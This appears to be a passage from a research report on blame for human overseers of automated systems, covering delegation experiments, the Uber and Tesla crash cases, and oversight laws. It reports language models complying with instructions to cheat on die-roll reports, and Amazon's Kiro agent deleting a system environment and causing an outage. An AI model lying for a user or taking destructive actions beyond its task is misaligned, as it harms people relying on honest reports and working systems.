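Having a useless alternative made people seem more in control, more of a cause and more deserving of punishment. This is some of the most direct evidence that an option can increase condemnation without offering any way to prevent the harm. However, the effect on punishment was only 0.17 standard deviations, and all the averages were near the bottom of the scale. The stories also said that one doctor "chooses" the treatment and that the other "is forced" to use it, so participants may again have been reacting to a decision as well as an option. They were also partly right about control, since a doctor who could give a placebo instead could have made failure certain.

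Martin and Cushman favour the second explanation, that a person with no choice seems less of a cause of the harm. In their last experiment, participants judged that people who chose the better option deserved more punishment than people who were forced to take it, but also rated their moral character as better. If anger about the harm made every judgement harsher, as culpable control might suggest, participants should have rated the choosers' character as worse too.

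Martin and Cushman think people punish this way because punishment can teach someone to act differently, so punishing a person who couldn't have acted differently is pointless. A nurse can learn to use a working button, but not to read a patient's notes in five seconds.

### Delegating to a machine

Bartling and Fischbacher also let some As delegate to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split, the same as the share of human Bs who chose it. When the die chose the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as after delegating to a human who chose it. Delegating to the die still reduced A's punishment, since As in this version who chose the unfair split directly lost 4.64. Recipients did not shift the punishment A avoided to B, who had no part in the decision and lost only 0.68, so total punishment fell.

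Unlike with a die, people usually delegate to AI systems because they expect them to do a job well. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people in Germany solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For about half, the agent was another participant, and for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, decided whether a third person got a bonus. That person could raise or cut the decision maker's pay by up to €4.

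Most of the "punishment" here was a smaller reward. Even when the answer was wrong, people added money on average:

| Agent available | Decision maker's own answer was wrong | Agent's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to humans, but they don't report a direct test of whether delegating helped more with an algorithm (44 cents) than with a human (10 cents). A calculation from their published figures suggests that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. They also mention no cost for adjusting someone's pay, so this is a weaker test of what people would give up to punish. Participants didn't delegate significantly more often to the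 algorithm (56%) than to a human (46%), and mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly.

We can't infer much about the German experiment from the die experiment, or the reverse, even though their results seem to conflict. When A uses a die, A gambles with other people's money for personal gain, whereas someone who hands a puzzle to an equally good algorithm gains nothing and may be trying to help.

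An overseer who receives advice from an AI system still makes the final decision. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could punish selfish decision makers who had received advice. They punished selfish behaviour less if the advice had been selfish, and more if it had been to act generously. They thought decision makers who followed an AI system's advice were more responsible than those who followed a human's, which agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that a bank employee seems more responsible when their partner is an AI system. However, they punished both groups of decision makers equally, which suggests that the employee may not be punished more for this extra responsibility.

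### What delegators do

Kirchkamp and Strobel used a version of the dictator game to study the people who share a decision, rather than those who judge them. According to a summary of their article, people made more selfish choices when they shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone, and behaved much the same with a human partner as with a computer. Sharing a decision at all may therefore matter more than the kind of partner. Their finding that the kind of partner doesn't affect how responsible people feel calls for some caution, because their earlier abstract reported a strong effect.

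In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied a task in which people could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than they had seen. Some participants delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing data to train it on, or setting a goal somewhere between honesty and profit. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80% cheated when they set a goal, and fewer did when they had to write rules. The overall pattern was the same whether people chose to delegate or had to.

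People who give the machine a goal can get it to lie without telling it to. Others gave written instructions. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." Someone who writes this has less detailed control over the report than someone who writes a rule, but can foresee the lie just as well. By the reasoning about derivative responsibility, that person is to blame for the lie.

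Human agents often refused fully dishonest instructions, while the machines were far more likely to comply. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The language models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates may not hold for current models. But the comparison shows that a delegator who replaces a person with a machine can lose someone who might refuse.

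### How far the games apply to overseers

In both the games and the rating studies, people mainly hold the person who made the harmful choice responsible, and having a choice can count against someone even if it couldn't have helped. The games also show that people will give up money to act on these judgements, but the sums are small. A recipient in Zurich could spend 3 francs to take 21 from a stranger, while a nurse could lose a career. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, also objects that dictator games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal splits of money. Some participants may see nothing wrong with an unequal split. In Zurich, 19 of 71 recipients took nothing from an A who chose the unfair split.

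Unlike a nurse, Player B also has no duty to protect the people affected by the decision. In the path model, people are blamed for unintended harm only if they had such a duty. B doesn't need any expertise either, because everyone can see which split is fair, whereas a nurse may need years of training to recognise a bad ranking. People who lack that training may find it hard to judge whether the nurse should have spotted it. The games might therefore understate blame for neglecting a duty, and they can't show how people judge an honest failure to notice something.

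Most importantly, none of these games lets players take back a decision they have delegated. To study an unused override, an experimenter could show A the die's choice and vary whether A can reverse it and has time to do so, as in the earlier triage experiment.

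## Who was held at fault in real accidents, and what the law says

After a real accident, the person who could have taken control may face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, while a player in one of these games can lose at most an evening's earnings. People also dispute facts that an experimenter would state, such as how many seconds that person had to react.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Drawing on two accidents, Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the machine in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did, and people still think the technology is sound.

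In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had opened correctly but then jammed open, draining cooling water. The operators had no direct reading of how much water was left and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended paying more attention to how people and machines interact. But it wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and news coverage in the following months concentrated on operator error.

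In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. At one point, one pilot pushed his stick forward while another pulled his back, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the system gave. American news reports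 led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned only further down that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on planes of this type.

The operators at Three Mile Island fit Elish's concept better than the pilots do. They acted on false information, which puts them in a worse position than the nurse who had no warning. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, and at first they had enough time. They may have lacked the skill, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. But passengers can reasonably expect an airline pilot to know how to recover from a stall, so whether the pilots deserve blame depends partly on who should have kept their skills from fading. In both accidents, the operators used their controls wrongly rather than failing to use an override.

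Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. Its operators delivered the overdoses, yet newspapers blamed the computer. She suggests two reasons. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no sign that anything had gone wrong except patients' complaints of pain. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and it is obvious that someone was at the controls.

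### What a case history can prove

A case history can show what happened and in what order. It can also refute a generalisation, as the Therac-25 refutes the idea that operators always take the blame. But Elish chose well-known accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. They also can't show that having a control option caused the blame, since we can't compare Three Mile Island with the same accident at a plant where the operators had no switch for the pumps.

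To say that people *misattributed* blame, we must also judge how much the operator deserved, which no chronology can establish. Elish limits her claim to how people perceive fault, mostly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Headlines are an imperfect guide even to perceived fault, because readers may not have drawn the conclusions that editors printed.

Court and investigation records are better evidence, but they are made for different purposes. Safety investigators look for anything that could be changed to prevent the next accident, even if it was nobody's fault. Prosecutors ask whether they can prove that a particular defendant committed a crime. Jurors in a civil case may have to divide the damages. They can therefore name different people for the same crash without contradicting each other.

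### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The main official record is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency investigates accidents but doesn't decide who is liable. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the report's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Blind Spot*.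 The system alerted Vasquez about a fifth of a second before the impact.

If Vasquez had been relying on that alert, she would have had less time to react than the nurse who had five seconds. But her job was to watch the road, and she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her.

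The NTSB also named contributing factors, most of them at Uber. The company assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and it did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Fortune (2019) adds that the unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

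| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators found | Her distraction was the probable cause | Its poor safety practices contributed |
| Criminal outcome | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, three years' supervised probation | No charges |

The prosecutor who reviewed the case against Uber announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety practices. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her distraction against the company's decisions.

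Elish, writing before the charges, expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones and used this crash as an example. She pointed out that within days the Tempe police chief had said Uber was probably not at fault and had refused to rule out charges against the driver. The outcome partly supports her, since only the driver got a criminal record, even though Uber had removed the second operator and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

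But Vasquez had a working override, the brake pedal, and she would probably have had time to press it if she had been looking. It is fair to blame her for looking at her phone, for the same reason that it is fair to blame a driver for getting drunk. If anything was unfair, it was how little happened to anyone else. That may be partly because criminal law handles one person's lapse more easily than a company's bad habits, for which dozens of employees may each be slightly at fault. A decision not to charge a company is therefore weak evidence of how much blame it deserves.

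The case is also relevant to the nurse whose mind wanders. Uber asked its operator to sit alone at night in a car that mostly drove itself and stay alert for something that almost never happened. If Uber should have expected the operator's attention to lapse, that adds to its fault. It does less to reduce hers, because reaching for a phone is more of a choice than daydreaming.

### Benavides v. Tesla

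On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. Autopilot can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it all the time. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

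Few overseers have had a better chance to prevent an accident. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on:

- McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at that speed is about eleven seconds.
- He also said that nothing had prevented him from acting to avoid the crash.
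- He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the 45-mile-per-hour limit that Autopilot applied on that road.
- He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching for them was his job.

According to the same order, Tesla's owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and roads with limited access, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but sounded no alarm. In the three months that McGee had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often got around the lockouts by parking, shifting back into drive and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. On the day of the crash, he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from another.

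McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, which left Tesla as the only defendant. Police had cited him for careless driving, according to Singleton Schreiber, the law firm that represented the victims. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

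Jurors don't publish their reasons, so we have to infer them from the verdict and the arguments they heard. According to Hanson Bridgett, another law firm, they found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. The victims' lawyers had argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for, didn't make sure drivers were paying attention, and didn't brake for the SUV. They also argued that Tesla had given drivers too little warning of the system's limits. In Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a law professor reads the verdict as a sign that jurors accepted the arguments about roads and driver attention.

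Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and that a company shouldn't have to pay when a reckless driver overrides its safety features. This argument is based on control, since it blames McGee for not preventing a crash he could have prevented.

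It shows clearly that McGee was at fault, but not that nobody else was. Tesla knew from its own records that he kept looking away, and it had months in which it could have stopped him from using Autopilot. Like McGee, it had a control option that it didn't use. Tesla's better argument is about causation. People drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and other drivers have run that stop sign. The victims' own expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that she couldn't be certain McGee would have left his phone alone if Autopilot had been unavailable. She thought he had relied on the car to make up for his lapses. His testimony gives this some support, since he said he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

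The punitive damages are harder to interpret as a judgement about control, because jurors may have been punishing Tesla partly for what it said before the crash and did afterwards. They heard about Elon Musk's claims for the technology and about how Tesla handled the crash data, and Tesla says this evidence inflamed them.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, several business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive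 damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. No decision on the appeal had been reported by late 2026.

The jury gave most of the fault to the person who could have taken over, as did participants in the experiments on Robyn and other supervising drivers. But it gave Tesla a far larger share than those participants gave the car's manufacturer. One reason may be that jurors spent weeks hearing what Tesla had done. That would fit Carro and Lagnado's result for the careless developer, but one trial can't confirm it, and Tesla was also the only party left to pay.

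Who was hurt also mattered. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's 67% share of the fault didn't count against them. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most American states. A driver who supervises badly and is hurt can therefore lose the whole claim, even if a jury finds the manufacturer a third to blame.

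A later Autopilot crash in Texas doesn't raise these questions, because the driver used the option to take control and doing so caused the harm. The Tesla crashed into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

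### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

Similar arguments have begun over AI agents. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a part in a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services the previous December. Engineers had let the agent change a system, and it had decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. Amazon publicly blamed user error rather than AI, saying that an engineer's access permissions were broader than they should have been and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

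Amazon may be right that narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, but a different decision by the agent would have prevented it too. People will call one or the other the cause depending on what they expected of each, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has a reason to prefer the permissions explanation. Like a programmer who turns off approvals, the engineer may have derivative responsibility. That depends on whether someone who gives a coding agent wide permissions should foresee that it might delete things, and on whether the engineer chose those permissions or even knew about them. Amazon also said it had since required a second person to review this kind of access, which suggests that it didn't see the problem as just one engineer's mistake.

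### Laws for people who can take over

Aviation has the simplest rule. Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Elish explains that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining component that can have failed.

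The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to reversing this for cars. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. If the car then speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. The government can instead take action against the company that obtained the authorisation and is legally answerable for how the car drives. Users-in-charge keep other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

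The car can issue a "transition demand", a request for the person to take over, which starts a transition period. When that period ends, the immunity ends too, and the person is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have touched the wheel. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose proposals led to the Act, thought that nobody should have to respond to events on the road without such a demand. Although the steering wheel is there throughout, leaving it alone can be an offence only after the transition period has ended.

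So the Act ties criminal responsibility to something like the ability to intervene. This works only if the warnings are good enough, and people can need longer to take over than designers expect. International rules for automated lane-keeping ordinarily require the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop. The British government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet had to decide what happens to someone who was asleep when the demand to take over came.

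Germany requires more of drivers. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when they realize, or obvious circumstances should make them realize, that the system can no longer cope. A person who activates the system still counts as the driver. German law presumes that a driver is at fault for an accident unless the driver can show otherwise, and separately makes the car's registered keeper pay for most harm whether or not anybody was at fault.

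The duty to notice obvious circumstances is reasonable when a tyre bursts or smoke fills the car, but it is less clear how it applies to someone who was reading, as the law allows, and missed roadworks that any attentive driver would have seen. If courts take "obvious" to mean obvious to a person watching the road, the permission to look away gives drivers little protection, whereas the German rule is close to the British one if the test is what a person reading a book would notice.

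Neither law would have helped McGee. Both apply to cars that can drive themselves within set limits, whereas Autopilot only assists a driver, who remains responsible throughout. Even in a British self-driving car, somebody pressing the accelerator would arguably be controlling it and so not be a user-in-charge. But a person who only dropped a phone and looked for it could be immune in one car and guilty in another with the same steering wheel and pedals, depending on whether the law allows that person to rely on the car to drive itself.

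### Laws for overseers and users of AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

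The Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk, so it would cover the hospital's tool. A button that locks before anyone can read the patient's notes would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as triage and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital therefore probably doesn't have to comply in 2026.

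These duties fall on the companies that make and use the systems. The Act doesn't require the nurse to press the button or grant immunity for not pressing it, so what happens to the nurse depends on national negligence and employment law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, may matter more to the dead man's family. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if it wasn't at fault. Someone else's act or omission may have contributed to the harm, but that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the triage tool was defective, its maker couldn't reduce the family's compensation because a nurse didn't use the override. In Florida, by contrast, McGee's share of the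 fault cut the compensation Tesla had to pay by two thirds.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault, so the law leaves the control and epistemic conditions roughly as they were. If the family sued a nurse in California, the nurse could argue that no one can read a patient's notes in five seconds, but not that the tool had made its own decision.

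| Law | Duty of the person who could intervene | Does leaving the option unused count against them? |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rule | Responsible for the aircraft at all times | Yes, in principle always |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Respond to a transition demand | Only once the transition period is over |
| German Road Traffic Act | Stay ready, and take over on request or when the need is obvious | Yes, if they should have noticed the need |
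| EU AI Act | None set by Article 14 | Left to national law |
| California AB 316 | None added | Left to ordinary rules on fault |

Under the British and German laws, a person's guilt depends on whether they got a warning or should have seen the problem. Having a steering wheel within reach is not enough. The laws draw a finer distinction than the ratings in many of the experiments, where mentioning a manual mode was enough to raise blame, partly because legislators write rules before anyone has died and without a particular driver in mind.

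### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and his criticism goes beyond the blame that falls on front-line staff. He argues that the policies assume people can do the oversight required of them, and that the evidence contradicts this. Research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that instructions and training don't reliably correct automation bias. If so, requiring a human overseer gives false reassurance. It also makes flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can defend a tool it could not otherwise justify by saying that a person always has the final say.

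Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe how lawmakers see that humans and machines are good at different things and assume that combining them will give the strengths of both. But a badly designed combination can have the weaknesses of both. For example, the machine may make mistakes quickly while the person is too slow or too bored to catch them.

Uber's test car was a combination of that kind. The company could switch off the emergency braking because there was a person in the seat, and that person could relax because the car nearly always drove without problems. But the crash is also evidence that a human driver can make such a system safer. If the NTSB is right, an attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg's life, and without a driver the car would have had no working safeguard. Human review also seems to have reduced the errors of Michigan's fraud-detection system, though it left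 far too many.

Making a person answer for a system also gives them a motive to check it before anything goes wrong, and it gives a bereaved family the chance to question someone, which they need. If that person stops feeling responsible, perhaps nobody else will start to, as the drone experiment suggested.

These arguments support holding somebody responsible, but they don't show that it should be the person closest to the machine. The British Act keeps a person in the driving seat who can take over, but makes a company answerable for the driving until that person has had a warning and time to respond. A hospital could similarly give the nurse an override but make the manager who approved the tool answerable for its rankings. The nurse would still be to blame for seeing the man's blood pressure fall and ignoring it.

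The *Benavides* verdict also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that a duty to supervise lets companies pass on all the blame. McGee knew he had that duty and neglected it, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. But the victims' lawyers needed four years and a large amount of internal data to win that verdict, and a nurse facing a disciplinary hearing the week after a death is unlikely to have that kind of time or data.

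Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. Crootof and colleagues would have lawmakers state what the human is there to do, since a person needs different things to catch errors than to comfort patients or explain decisions. Either requirement would have exposed the problem with the five-second lock. To meet Green's, the hospital would have had to test nurses on the tool with some bad rankings and count how many they corrected in time.
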